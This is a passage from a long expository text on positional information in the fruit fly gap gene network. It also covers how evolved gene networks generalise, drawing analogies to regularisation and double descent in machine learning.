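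Biologists traditionally described each gap gene as on in some regions and off in others. Under that description, one gene can carry at most 1 bit and four genes at most 4. Dubuis and colleagues found that single genes carry between 1.75 bits (knirps) and 2.26 bits (hunchback), so the intermediate levels must be reproducible enough to carry information. The four values add up to far more than the joint total because the information in the genes partly overlaps.

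Bauer, Petkova and colleagues (2020), in *Trading bits in the readout from a genetic network*, calculated how much information about position is lost if cells read a protein's level only as on or off. In their data, the level of Hunchback carried 2.09 bits about position. They tried every possible cutoff between "off" and "on", and the best one, at about a third of the maximum level, kept 0.92 bits. Two cutoffs kept 1.4 bits. Keeping all the information took eight or nine distinguishable levels, which is about 3 bits about the protein's level for 2 bits about position.

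If each on/off switch turns on above its own cutoff, distinguishing eight levels takes seven switches. These switches repeat much of one another's information, because a level that passes a high cutoff also passes every lower one. Three switches have enough combined settings (2³ = 8), but they could distinguish all eight levels only if some turned off again as the level rose further. There is evidence that hunchback protein activates genes at some DNA sites and represses them at others, so switches that turn off again are possible, but nobody has shown that the embryo reads its gap genes with so few switches.

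### The information bottleneck

A cell responds to a protein when molecules of that protein bind to the cell's DNA. The molecules are scarce and arrive by chance, so the response reflects the protein's level only roughly. Bauer and colleagues asked how much positional information a cell could get from such a limited measurement, whatever the molecular details.

They used the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. Call the cell's internal readout C. It might be the average time that a protein spends on a binding site, for example. Two quantities describe it:

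- The capacity it uses, I(C;g), is the number of bits that the readout carries about the protein levels.
- The information it retains, I(C;x), is the number of bits that the readout carries about position.

A good readout retains a lot while using little capacity, and the method looks for the one that maximises

I(C;x) − T × I(C;g)

where T is the price of a bit of capacity, counted in bits about position. The calculation has four steps:

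1. Estimate from many embryos how often each combination of protein levels occurs at each position.
2. Choose a price T and the number of states that C can take.
3. Search all rules that assign levels to states, including rules with some randomness, for the one with the highest score.
4. Record the capacity and the retained information, then change the price and repeat.

The resulting curve shows the most positional information any readout could retain at each capacity. The curve can't rise above the capacity, because a readout can't carry more information about position than it carries about the proteins. It also can't rise above the positional information in the proteins.

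Suppose a protein has four equally common levels, and that the lower two occur only in the front half of the embryo and the upper two only in the back half. Within each half, the level varies randomly between the two. A readout that distinguishes all four levels uses 2 bits of capacity and retains 1 bit about position. A readout that distinguishes only the lower pair from the upper pair uses 1 bit of capacity and retains the same 1 bit about position. If a readout's score is its bits about position minus 0.5 times its capacity in bits, the first scores 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 and the second scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second readout is a lossy compression that discards only detail irrelevant to position.

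The loss function of a variational autoencoder includes a similar penalty on information. But the autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, while the readout only has to preserve the input's information about position.

A readout of all four gap genes together can keep much of the positional information with 4 bits of capacity, but it needs 8 bits or more to extract all of it. The best 4-bit readout sorts combinations of expression levels into categories, rather than giving each gene one on/off switch. Some of the boundaries between these categories follow the ratio of hunchback to Krüppel. Readouts that compress each gene separately retain substantially less information at the same total capacity.

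A single regulatory element can transmit an estimated 1 to 3 bits, so an embryo would need several elements, each working near its physical limit, to extract all the available positional information. Pair-rule genes do have several enhancers, stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins bind to control a gene, and these respond to combinations of gap proteins. Biologists already knew this, so the theory explains the arrangement after the fact. The curve also shows the best that any readout could do, not the measured performance of a living cell.

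### Predicting stripes in mutants

Information can be present in the gap proteins without the embryo using it. Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decoding of Cellular Identities in a Genetic Network*, tested whether the embryo does use it. They began with 38 normal embryos, stained during a window of about four minutes. At each position they measured the average level of each gap protein and how the four levels varied together, which makes 14 numbers per position. Bayes' rule then gave the probability of each position for any combination of levels:

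P(x\*|g) ∝ P(g|x\*)

Here x\* is the implied position, where a cell with those levels would lie in a normal embryo. The calculation gives every position equal probability before the levels are known. This decoder is optimal, meaning that no other method can estimate position better from the same four levels.

Petkova and colleagues then studied six kinds of mutant embryo, each lacking one or two of the three maternal signals. A cell in one of these embryos may have protein levels that match those at a distant position in a normal embryo. If the cell interprets those levels as the decoder does, it should make whatever stripe normally forms there.

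In mutants without bicoid, the head-end signal, cells 70% of the way from head to tail had the levels that normally occur at 75%, where the seventh stripe of the pair-rule gene even-skipped forms. The stripe should therefore have moved to 70%, and it had. Cells at 23% also had the levels that normally occur at 75%, so the decoder predicted a second copy of the seventh stripe near the head, and the embryos had a stripe there.

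For nearly all of the 70 identifiable stripes across the six kinds of mutant, the predicted and measured positions agreed to within the variation between embryos. The decoder also predicted where stripes would be blurred or vary in number. It missed three stripes and predicted three that did not appear. One failure occurred where the mutant's combination of levels lay outside the range in normal embryos. When Petkova and colleagues reduced the levels to on and off, the decoder gave ambiguous positions even in normal embryos and no meaningful predictions for mutants.

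A good fit to normal embryos would have been much weaker evidence. In a normal embryo, the gap protein levels, the maternal signals and the distance from the head all vary together, so a formula based on any of them could match the stripes. A mutation breaks that relationship. At 23% of the way along the bicoid mutant, a formula based on distance from the head predicts an early stripe, while one based on the gap proteins predicts the seventh, so they can't both be right. The same kind of intervention helps decide when a decodable state counts as a representation.

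Testing a model on data that weren't used to fit it also guards against overfitting, which is why *The Drosophila Gap Gene Network Is Composed of Two Parallel Toggle Switches* fits a model of the gap genes to normal embryos and then tests it on mutants. Petkova and colleagues call their predictions parameter-free because they estimated the decoder from normal embryos and adjusted nothing to fit the mutants.

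The test has two limits. First, the mutant embryos contained mostly familiar combinations of gap protein levels in unfamiliar places, since 98% of the levels in mutants were closer to the average than the most unusual levels in normal embryos. The decoder's success therefore doesn't show that it works on combinations that normal embryos never produce. Second, removing a maternal signal changes the gap proteins indirectly, and Bialek points out that maternal signals can also act directly on pair-rule genes. Changing a gap protein's level while leaving the maternal signals alone would separate the two effects.

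Claussen, Brauns and Streichan (2025), in *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis*, conclude that the result shows what the molecular machinery does but not how it does it. In the terms used earlier, the result supports a claim of shared mathematics, but it doesn't show that enhancers apply Bayes' rule step by step or that evolution produced them through anything like training.

### Optimal for which quantity?

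Petkova and colleagues' decoder is optimal for estimating position from four protein levels in one cell at one moment. Dubuis and colleagues claim more broadly that selection has made the gap gene network transmit as much information as its limited number of molecules allows. A network does this when it uses each input in proportion to how reliable it is. Since the cells are almost evenly spaced, the error in position should then be the same everywhere. Dubuis and colleagues found that it nearly is.

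One would also expect a constant error if each part of the body simply needed to be accurate to about one cell, whether or not the network sent as many bits as it could. Showing that a trait is useful does not show that selection favoured it for that use. Claussen and colleagues caution that biological systems need not be optimal "in any obvious sense", and that part of the aim of the research is to find out what they are optimised for.

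"Position" stands in for cell fate, because neighbouring cells along the embryo go on to take almost entirely different roles, as *How does an organism extract relevant information from transcription factor concentrations?* explains. Embryos vary in length, and the proteins might have marked absolute distance from one end. *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* points out that earlier calculations implicitly measured position as a fraction of the embryo's length instead. It reports that the stripes and boundaries do scale with the embryo.

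The order of the cells may matter more than their exact places. Tkačik and colleagues found that part of the variation between embryos comes from the whole pattern shifting slightly towards one end. In one of their sets of embryos, correcting for these shifts raised the positional information from 4.2 to 4.7 bits. Such a shift is less harmful than independent errors of the same size because it leaves the cells in the right order. An embryo that is optimal for keeping cells in order may therefore not place each one as exactly as possible.

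### How much variation near-optimal performance allows

If a biological system is close to optimal, one might expect its parameters to have precise values, yet they often vary a great deal between individuals. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, argue that the two observations are compatible. Near the best setting θ\*, performance F falls off roughly as

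F(θ) ≈ F_max − ½ Σ λₖ dₖ²

where dₖ is the distance from the best setting along one combination of parameters, and λₖ is how sharply performance falls in that direction. If λ is 100 for one combination and 1 for another, a change of 0.01 in the first costs as much as a change of 0.1 in the second, namely 0.005. Selection for good performance would therefore control the first combination much more tightly.

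For the fly, the parameters were the boundaries that divide hunchback and Krüppel levels into a few categories, and performance was the amount of information about position that the categories kept. The values of λ differed by a factor of ten or more. In a model of three groups of neurons that produce a feeding rhythm in crabs, they differed by a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations of parameters could vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on performance.

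The same analysis applies to a trained network. An image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, trained until it labelled every training image correctly, had about ten combinations of parameters that mattered strongly, as many as there were categories. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the network still fitted them all, but training now increased the number of combinations that mattered. The number of combinations that mattered little therefore depended on the task as well as on the number of parameters.

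A part can be necessary even when some parameters can vary freely. In the fly, the combinations that can vary freely mix many thresholds, so removing a whole gap gene would still reduce performance. The amount of variation a system can tolerate also depends on its task. Light receptors scattered at random over a simulated retina gathered almost as much information per cell as receptors in a regular grid, which fits the irregular arrangement in the human eye. In an insect's compound eye, the receptors are arranged almost perfectly regularly. Their spacing sets the size of each lens, and a change in that size blurs the image.

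This weakens one common objection to optimality, but it also limits what optimality can explain. Bialek estimates that a conventional model of the gap gene network needs at least 56 parameters, and hopes that an optimisation principle could replace fitting them one by one. If many parameter settings perform almost equally well, the principle can predict the network's performance and the few combinations of parameters that are tightly constrained, but the remaining values depend on chance, history or some other constraint.

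### Information from neighbouring cells

A cell's own gap proteins don't give it enough information to identify a unique position, yet the stripes seem to require single-cell precision. *Finding the last bits of positional information* (McGough, Casademunt and colleagues, 2023) showed that errors in different cells are correlated over long distances. These correlations rule out many arrangements of the whole embryo, so each cell needs less information of its own. But it was unclear how a cell could use a correlation with another cell far away.

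Erez, Friedman and Nitzan (2026), in *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification*, found that strong correlations between adjacent cells are enough to produce the long-range correlations. They built a decoder that uses the protein levels in a cell and in its neighbours. The neighbours' levels show the local slope, which helps distinguish two places that have the same level of a protein but lie on opposite sides of a peak. Noise that neighbouring cells share also largely cancels out in the difference between their levels.

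In the fly, this reduced the error from about 1% of the embryo's length to about 0.2%. Erez and colleagues made the same comparison in gastruloids, which are clusters of mouse stem cells that imitate early development, and in the mouse neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

| Tissue | Bits from one cell | Bits with neighbours | Bits needed for a unique position |
|---|---|---|---|
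| Fly embryo | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Gastruloid | 4.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Mouse neural tube | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The fly's requirement is higher than the 5.9 bits that Dubuis and colleagues gave because it is based on about 90 distinct positions instead of 58. The evidence is weaker for the other two tissues, where researchers stained the genes separately and averaged the levels over many cells. In the neural tube, the information was enough along 89% of the axis.

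An optimal decoder can't do worse with more input, so the extra bits alone aren't evidence that cells use them. A better test is whether including the neighbours' levels improves predictions of the cell's behaviour. Erez and colleagues trained their decoder on 254 normal embryos and applied it to others. It predicted the pair-rule patterns more accurately than a decoder limited to one cell. In mutants, it gave less ambiguous positions, though its predictions improved only moderately.

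This makes it less clear what "optimal" means in the earlier result. If cells respond to their neighbours, Petkova and colleagues' decoder is a good approximation to a process with more inputs. If they don't, the embryo makes near-optimal use of each cell's own proteins but leaves other available information unused. Erez and colleagues show only that the information is sufficient, and propose no particular mechanism for passing it between cells. The proteins might also have had this smooth pattern before any cell responded to its neighbours. To distinguish these possibilities, they suggest disrupting communication between cells during development.

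## Testing whether an evolved system generalises

The fly mutants mostly had familiar combinations of proteins in unfamiliar places, so they did not test generalisation. Testing whether an evolved system generalises means dividing environments into training and test sets, as a programmer divides digit images. The training environments are those in which selection acted on the lineage, and the test environments are those the lineage never encountered.

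Training and test conditions are harder to separate for a lineage than for a network, because nobody has a list of the environments the lineage has lived in. Many gut bacteria, for example, have a pump that expels both bile salts and several antibiotics. The pump may have generalised from bile salts to antibiotics, or the bacteria's ancestors may already have encountered some antibiotics, since soil microbes made them long before people did.

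Even if the drugs were new to the lineage, one useful trait would be weak evidence of generalisation. Bacteria have thousands of genes and face many new conditions, so some genes will help somewhere by chance, and those are the cases people notice. A better test uses a class of new environments, chosen before anyone sees the results, and compares the lineage with one that has a different history. The new environments must also share some regularity with the lineage's past ones, or there is nothing to generalise from.

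Biologists use "generalisation" for two different things, so researchers also have to state which one they are measuring. One is how well organisms do when they first meet a new environment, which corresponds to a network's accuracy on new digits. The other is how fast their descendants adapt to that environment, which is a measure of evolvability and corresponds to how quickly a network retrains.

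### Goals that share parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, ran such a test on simulated logic circuits. Each circuit had up to twelve simple gates, four yes-or-no inputs (x, y, w and z) and one output. Its genome was a string of bits that set the wiring, and its fitness was the share of the 16 input combinations that gave the right output. For 100,000 generations, some populations of 5,000 circuits had the same goal of answering yes if x and y differ, or if w and z differ. For other populations the goal changed every 20 generations, for instance from "x and y differ" to "x and y are the same". Every goal required one calculation on x and y, another on w and z, and a third to combine the results.

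The circuits that evolved under changing goals could switch back to an earlier goal with only one or two mutations, which shows memory rather than generalisation. To test for generalisation, Parter and colleagues set new goals with the same layout but with a calculation that had not appeared in either group's earlier goals, such as "x and y are both yes". They mixed equal numbers of circuits from the two histories and let them compete. Descendants of the circuits with changing goals took over in about 70% of the runs. When the new goal was a random function of the four inputs, each group won about half the time.

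So the circuits generalised only within a narrow class of functions. Four yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, functions, and only 520 of them have the layout that the changing goals shared. Tests on goals drawn from all 65,536 would have shown no generalisation.

Parter and colleagues also evolved RNA molecules to fold into target shapes. Molecules that had evolved under changing targets adapted faster to new combinations of familiar parts, but not to a shape with an unfamiliar part. When successive goals shared no parts, the populations could sometimes readapt quickly to old goals, but they adapted poorly to new ones.

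### Learning eight bodies from three

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) uses a model closer to development. Its gene regulatory network has 16 genes, one for each trait of a simple body. The traits form four modules of four, which the researchers draw as parts of an insect, such as the antennae and front wings. Each module has two useful states, which are opposite in every trait.

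Four modules with two useful states each give 16 useful bodies. In this network, the exact opposite of any stable body is also stable, so a network that learns one body also learns its opposite. Kouvaris and colleagues therefore counted one body from each pair, which left a class of eight, and selected the network on three of them.

The researchers give the total number of possible bodies as 2¹² in one place and as 16 bits in another. The second figure is right, because the supplement to the preprint, *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015), confirms that there are 16 two-state traits, which allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, bodies. The smaller figure may come from holding one module fixed, as the researchers did to pick out their eight bodies, which leaves twelve free traits.

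The genotype has two parts, the starting activity of each gene and a table of 256 regulatory weights. Development takes ten steps, in which the activity pᵢ of gene i changes according to

pᵢ(t+1) = 0.8 pᵢ(t) + tanh(0.5 Σ bᵢⱼ pⱼ(t))

Here bᵢⱼ is the influence of gene j on gene i, and tanh is a curve that keeps the total influence between −1 and 1. The fitness of the finished body P, rescaled so that each trait lies between −1 and 1, is

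fitness = ½(1 + P·S/16) − λc

where S is the target body and P·S adds up the products of the matching traits. A perfect match scores 1, and a body that matches in half its traits scores 0.5. The term λc is a cost on the regulatory weights, which Kouvaris and colleagues first set to zero. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Start with all weights at zero and choose the first target.
2. Make a mutant with a small random change to one gene's starting activity and, less often, much smaller changes to the weights.
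3. Let both genotypes develop, and keep the mutant only if its body is fitter.
4. After K generations, switch to the next target, and keep cycling through the three.
5. At the end, freeze the weights, develop 5,000 bodies from random starting activities, and count the results.

Selection does not act on the bodies in the last step, so they show what the evolved network tends to produce by itself. With 24 million generations in total, the result depended on K.

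| Generations per target (K) | Bodies that the network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise body that was not among the targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new bodies from the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

Each module of the compromise body had the state most common among the three targets. The body shared three of its four modules with every target, so it scored 0.75 in every environment. A body that fully matched one target scored 1 there but only 0.5 on each of the others, averaging 0.67. When the target changed every two generations, the weights could not adapt fast enough, so evolution favoured the compromise body, which had the higher average score. With very slow switching, the network became so specialised in the early targets that it never learned the later ones.

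Kouvaris and colleagues compare K to the learning rate, with slow switching corresponding to a high rate. No value of K produced all eight bodies.

### Noise and costly connections

They then fixed K at 20,000 and followed the network through 150 cycles of the three targets, or 9 million generations. Its match to the whole class improved at first, then got worse while its match to the three targets kept improving. This is the pattern of overfitting, and the researchers tried three standard machine-learning remedies. Adding random noise to the targets helped slightly, delaying the overfitting but not stopping it. A penalty on the squares of the weights kept the match to the class near its best level. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, which favours fewer connections, produced all eight bodies, with a test error of zero.

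The two costs have different effects because of chance correlations in the training set. Traits in the same module always change together, so the average product of their values is 1 or −1. Traits in different modules vary independently across the class, but the training set has only three targets, too few to show this, and the average product for any two such traits is ⅓ or −⅓. The network overfits these weak correlations.

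A penalty on absolute size reduces every weight by the same amount until it reaches zero. If it takes 0.4 off weights of 1 and 0.33, they become 0.6 and 0, and the accidental link disappears. A penalty on squares shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so the same weights might become 0.5 and 0.17, and the accidental link remains. The absolute penalty worked best at λ = 0.22 and over a range around it. At λ = 0.4 it removed the useful links too, and the network learned nothing.

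Kouvaris and colleagues also measured evolvability by freezing the weights, letting only the starting activities evolve, and counting the generations needed to reach each of the eight targets. Networks that had evolved with noise or with either cost adapted faster than the control network, and those with the absolute cost adapted by far the fastest.

### Limits of the simulation

The test error covers all eight bodies, including the three that selection had favoured, so partial scores do not separate memory from generalisation. The perfect score avoids this problem because it also requires success on the five unseen bodies.

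Kouvaris and colleagues also chose the noise level and connection costs that gave the best match to the whole class. This leaks information in the same way as choosing a digit network's settings by its test score. A real organism's connection costs come from its metabolism, and nothing adjusts them to suit future environments. The results for noise and for the cost on squared weights are therefore best cases. The cost on absolute weights is less open to this objection because it worked over a range of values.

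Generalisation also depends on the training set. In the preprint, Kouvaris and colleagues tried every possible set of training bodies. They used a formula that links traits that occur together, rather than simulating selection. The absolute cost helped in most cases and gave perfect generalisation whenever the set contained more than half of the class. It made no difference with one or two bodies, and sometimes made little difference with three to eight.

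Finally, the class suits the cost, because its modules vary independently and the right network therefore has no links between them. *How to fit in* (Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson, 2020) shows what happens when the two don't match. Its simulated cells sense three yes-or-no signals, such as the presence of a chemical, and must switch one gene on or off in response. Selection acted on four of the eight combinations of signals, and the other four were used as the test.

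The cells did better than chance on the unseen combinations when the right response was a simple function of the signals, such as following one of them, and worse than chance when it was complex, such as depending on whether two signals differ. A moderate penalty on connections improved the results for simple responses and worsened them for complex ones. Training on one task can also fail to help with another. The compressed digit network, for example, took longer than a random one to learn pictures of clothing. Generalisation therefore depends on how well the system fits the class of new cases.

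### Double descent

Kouvaris and colleagues explained overfitting with the textbook rule that a network with more connections than necessary will tend to memorise accidental features of its training examples. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that a model's error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows, whereas in the textbook picture it keeps rising after the first fall.

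In one experiment, researchers fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model calculated N fixed random features of an image and learned a weight for each. When several sets of weights fitted the images equally well, the researchers used the set with the smallest sum of squares. As N increased, the error on new digits fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, until the model was useless on them at N = 10,000, the number of training images. With more features the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. The size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly is called the interpolation threshold. For an ordinary neural network, the threshold came when the number of parameters was about the number of images times the number of outputs. With 4,000 images and ten outputs, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

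At the threshold, there is essentially only one exact fit, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every training point, including the noisy ones. A larger model has many exact fits, and some of them are smooth. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, 4,000 random features gave a smoother curve than 40 did, with an overall weight size of about 159 instead of 695. The extra features helped because the fitting procedure favoured small weights. Belkin and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms used to train ordinary neural networks also favour small weights.

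### Frank's prediction for living things

Frank (2026) applies this result to evolution in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. Regulatory connections and their strengths are the parameters, past environments are the training data, selection is the optimiser, and new environments are the test data. A fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genotype, then corresponds to training error, so two genotypes with the same fitness may perform very differently in an environment new to the lineage. For example, one nervous system might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, and another snakes in general.

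Frank predicts that larger regulatory networks will tend to find the general solutions, and he gives three reasons from recent theory. First, simple solutions fill larger regions of the space of possible parameters, so learning is more likely to end up in them. Second, spare parameters help a system separate accidental features from the real pattern. Third, they spread the remaining errors over many directions, so a change of environment exposes only a few small ones.

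Yeast should generalise more than bacteria, because its gene regulation is more complex, and multicellular organisms should generalise more than single cells. A second prediction comes from a version of double descent in which error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. Frank therefore expects recently evolved circuits to be brittle and older ones to be more general.

The article presents no new data or code, so these predictions are hypotheses. The predicted order also depends on where each organism sits on the curve. As size increases, error falls to the lowest point of the textbook curve, rises until the threshold, then falls again. If bacteria were near the lowest point and yeast were near the threshold, yeast would generalise worse. Locating the threshold would require counting the separate cases in a lineage's history, and nobody knows how to do that for a real organism.

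### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kouvaris and colleagues found that pressure for fewer connections improves generalisation, while Frank expects more connections to improve it. The two claims concern different settings. Kouvaris and colleagues changed the penalty on connections in a network of fixed size, whereas Frank compares networks of different sizes under a weak penalty.

Machine learning offers a case where both are right. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that in certain linear models with the best possible cost on squared weights, a larger model never does worse on average. The peak at the threshold disappears. In one of their settings, the best cost is

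λ = dσ²/‖β‖²

where d is the number of inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and ‖β‖² is the strength of the true pattern. With 500 inputs, a σ of 0.5 and a pattern of strength 1, λ is 125. If the noise doubles to σ = 1, the best cost is four times as high. Nakkiran and colleagues also found in experiments that a well-chosen cost can reduce or remove the peak in neural networks. On this evidence, a large gene network whose connections carry a suitable cost should do at least as well as a small one.

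Researchers still disagree about whether large networks need a penalty on complexity to generalise. Frank thinks that biology penalises complexity only weakly, and that evolution therefore goes through the whole double descent curve. The simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues offers some evidence against relying on size alone. Their network had 256 weights and learned three targets of 16 traits, or 48 numbers. That is about five times the threshold by Belkin and colleagues' way of counting, but the network still overfitted when there was no penalty on complexity.

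This evidence is limited because the network stores bodies instead of turning inputs into outputs, so the count may not apply to it. The error might also have fallen again after more than 9 million generations. Running the same simulation with 32, 64 and 128 traits, and an equal number of genes each time, would show whether larger networks overfit less.

The strength of connection costs in nature is also uncertain. Brun-Usan and colleagues note that researchers typically cannot demonstrate these costs experimentally, although extra molecules take energy to make. The effect of a connection cost also depends on population size, because selection removes unneeded connections more effectively in large populations. Bacteria may therefore have small networks that the cost affects strongly, while animals have large networks that it barely affects. Any difference in how well they generalise could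 come from network size or from the connection cost.

### From gradient descent to selection

Frank calls natural selection a basic learning algorithm and concludes that the theory of generalisation applies to it. But double descent depends on which of the many exact fits to the training data the learning procedure reaches, and selection may not reach the same one as gradient descent.

Suppose that, throughout a plant's past, cold weather always came with short days, and that the best response to the two together was 1. The plant's response is the sum of the weights for whichever cues are present, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the past perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at ½ each. In a cold spell during long days, the plant's response will be ½.

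Selection with small random mutations also moves the weights towards a total of 1. Once the total is 1, mutations that shift strength from one weight to the other don't affect fitness, so they can spread by chance. After 10,000 such mutations of 0.01 in random directions, each weight will typically have changed by about 1, for instance to 1.5 and −0.5. The plant would then respond to cold alone with 1.5. Gradient descent does not drift this way, because its steps are zero once the fit is exact. A fitness penalty on squared weights would pull the weights back towards ½ each, but only if it were strong enough to outweigh chance.

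Frank's argument about large regions depends less on gradients, because a random search is also more likely to find a large region than a small one. Brun-Usan and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They generated about 100,000 random gene networks without selection, and most did not respond to the signals. Among those that did, complex responses were about ten times rarer than simple ones. Gene networks can therefore be biased towards simple responses even without selection.

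But that result doesn't show that the preference grows with network size. In the same random sample, the most complex responses appeared mainly in networks with more genes and dense, strong connections. If this holds more widely, adding genes and connections could make it easier to fit the past in a complicated way, whereas Frank's argument depends on the opposite. The generalisation tests used only 12-gene networks, so they don't show how size affects generalisation.

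### When the machine-learning theory changes

The finding of double descent came a year after Kouvaris and colleagues' article. Their simulation result stands, since the network still overfits and the absolute cost still fixes the problem. But the finding weakened their general explanation, which assumed that unnecessary connections lead to overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues then showed that the peak depends on the cost, so anyone making a prediction from double descent now has to state how strong the cost is.

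Anyone who borrows a theorem should therefore distinguish three things: the observation about the organism or simulation, the theorem, and the assumption that the organism meets the theorem's conditions. When the theory changes, the observation still stands, but the explanation and any predictions based on it need rechecking.

Two competing theories also make it easy to explain any result afterwards. If yeast generalises better than bacteria, researchers can credit its larger network, and if bacteria do better, they can credit the pruning of theirs. Researchers therefore need to state their prediction and choose their measure of size before the test. For a method that averages many decision trees, Belkin and colleagues measured size by the number of branch end points up to the threshold and by the number of trees beyond it. Changing the measure partway along the curve makes a second descent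 harder to interpret. In gene networks, size could mean the number of genes, connections or DNA sites that regulate genes, and these need not increase together.

### Whether selection can favour evolvability

Selection favours organisms that leave more offspring now, but the ability to produce useful variants for a future environment helps only when that environment arrives. Kouvaris and colleagues accept this objection and add that selection nearly always reduces variation when it can control it.

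The simulation has no lineages competing over the long term. It keeps a single genotype and replaces it with a mutant only if the mutant is fitter in the present environment, after a penalty for its connections. The new bodies are a by-product of selection for fitting several targets in turn while keeping that penalty low. So evolvability can increase without selection for it.

Direct selection for evolvability needs competing lineages, as in the populations of circuits. Suppose that after each change of environment one lineage adapts in 2 generations and another in 10, and that fitness is 0.8 before adapting and 1 afterwards. For eight generations only the faster lineage is adapted, so its numbers grow relative to the other's by a factor of (1/0.8)⁸, or about 6. Suppose also that its more flexible wiring keeps its fitness 0.1% lower than it would otherwise be. If the environment changes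 every 20 generations, this reduces its relative numbers by only 2% between changes, and it soon takes over. If the environment changes every 10,000 generations, its relative numbers fall to about 0.00005 of what they were, which a sixfold gain can't make up for. The two effects balance when changes are about 1,800 generations apart.

When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and gave larger simulated circuits a small disadvantage, the circuits' tendency to produce useful new functions fell sharply within a few tens of generations.

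Sex makes direct selection for evolvability harder. A gene variant that makes useful mutations more likely benefits from them only while they share a genome, and recombination separates them unless they lie close together on the DNA. Parter and colleagues' results held with or without recombination, but the goals in their simulations changed every 20 generations. Selection for evolvability is most plausible in mainly asexual organisms whose surroundings change often and in recurring ways. Many bacteria fit that description better than large animals, yet Frank expects animals to generalise most.

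Frank's argument doesn't require selection for evolvability, because he suggests that regulatory networks grew mainly through neutral change and robustness. But he also proposes that the link between complexity and generalisation may have been a primary driving force in evolutionary history. This would mean that lineages with larger networks survived or diversified more because they generalised. An experiment showing that large networks generalise would not be enough to support this claim, which would need evidence from the history of lineages.

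### An experiment on network size

A comparison of yeast with bacteria would be a poor test of Frank's prediction. The two differ in population size, cell structure, sexual reproduction and past environments as well as in the size of their networks. A simulation can change the size and keep the rest the same:

1. Define a class of environments. Five yes-or-no signals give 32, and a rule sets the right response in each, for example "on if at least three signals are present". Repeat the whole experiment with simpler and more complex rules.
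2. Divide the environments at random into 16 for training, 8 for choosing settings such as the cost of connections, and 8 for a single final test.
3. Build networks that range from too few adjustable connections to fit the training environments to a hundred times more than enough.
4. Let each network evolve by mutation and selection until it responds correctly in all 16 training environments, and then for much longer.
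5. Record its responses in the test environments before selection acts there. Then let it evolve in them, and count the generations it needs.
6. Repeat with no cost, a weak cost and the cost that works best on the 8 environments set aside for choosing it, in small and large populations.

Including networks too small to fit the training environments lets the experimenter measure the threshold instead of calculating it from a formula. If Frank is right, error in the test environments will fall as networks grow beyond the threshold, even with little or no penalty on connections. If the error stays level or rises, his prediction fails for this kind of network. If large networks do better only when the penalty is set to its best value, size helps only under a condition that evolution may not meet.

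Two controls are necessary. The first assigns each training environment a random response, so there is no rule to find and networks of every size should get about 4 of the 8 test responses right. The second generates random networks, without evolving them, and keeps those that happen to fit the training environments. If these generalise as well as the evolved networks, the generalisation comes from the way gene networks turn signals into responses, and evolution need not have done more than fit the training environments.

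A laboratory version could use yeast strains that differ only in how many extra regulatory genes the researchers have added. Four conditions, such as heat, salt, acidity and a poor sugar, each present or absent, give 16 combinations. The researchers would evolve replicate populations in eight combinations, then immediately measure their growth in the other eight. They would need to subtract the growth of each strain's ancestor, because the added genes might change growth before any evolution. Lines evolved in a single constant condition would show how much of any improvement comes from general adaptation to the laboratory. The researchers would also have to sequence the evolved lines, because the yeast might adapt through a few mutations unrelated to the added genes.

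Frank's prediction about older circuits is harder to test in living species. The surviving old circuits are those that kept working through many changes of environment, so they would look more general even if age itself had no effect. In a simulation, researchers can also count the circuits that disappeared.

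## Testing robustness and asking where it came from

A gene circuit that has kept working through many environmental changes must be robust to at least some of them. A useful claim about robustness specifies the disturbance, its size, and the function that survives it.

One formula makes all three explicit. It comes from *Control of primary metabolism by a virulence regulatory network promotes robustness*, a study of a bacterium that attacks plants:

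R = (disturbances under which the trait stays above a threshold) / (disturbances tried)

Suppose a biologist makes 100 yeast mutants, each missing a different gene. 80 of them grow at more than half the normal rate, but only 60 grow at more than 95% of it. Robustness is 0.8 by the first threshold and 0.6 by the second. Both figures describe single deletions in one laboratory medium, so they don't predict the effect of losing two genes or changing the medium.

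The disturbances that machine-learning researchers study have biological counterparts of varying quality.

| Machine learning | Nearest biological case | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy inputs | Fluctuating temperature, food or chemical signals | Good |
| Perturbed weights | Mutations in regulatory DNA | Good for small changes, but mutations can also delete or copy whole genes |
| Noise in the hidden units as the network runs | Molecular noise inside cells | Good |
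| Shifted data | An environment new to the lineage | Good, and the same thing as a test of generalisation |
| Adversarial inputs | Parasites and mimics that evolve to exploit a host's responses | Partial |

A mutation lasts and passes to offspring, while molecular noise changes from minute to minute and differs between cells with the same DNA. People often confuse the two because both alter how a cell works.

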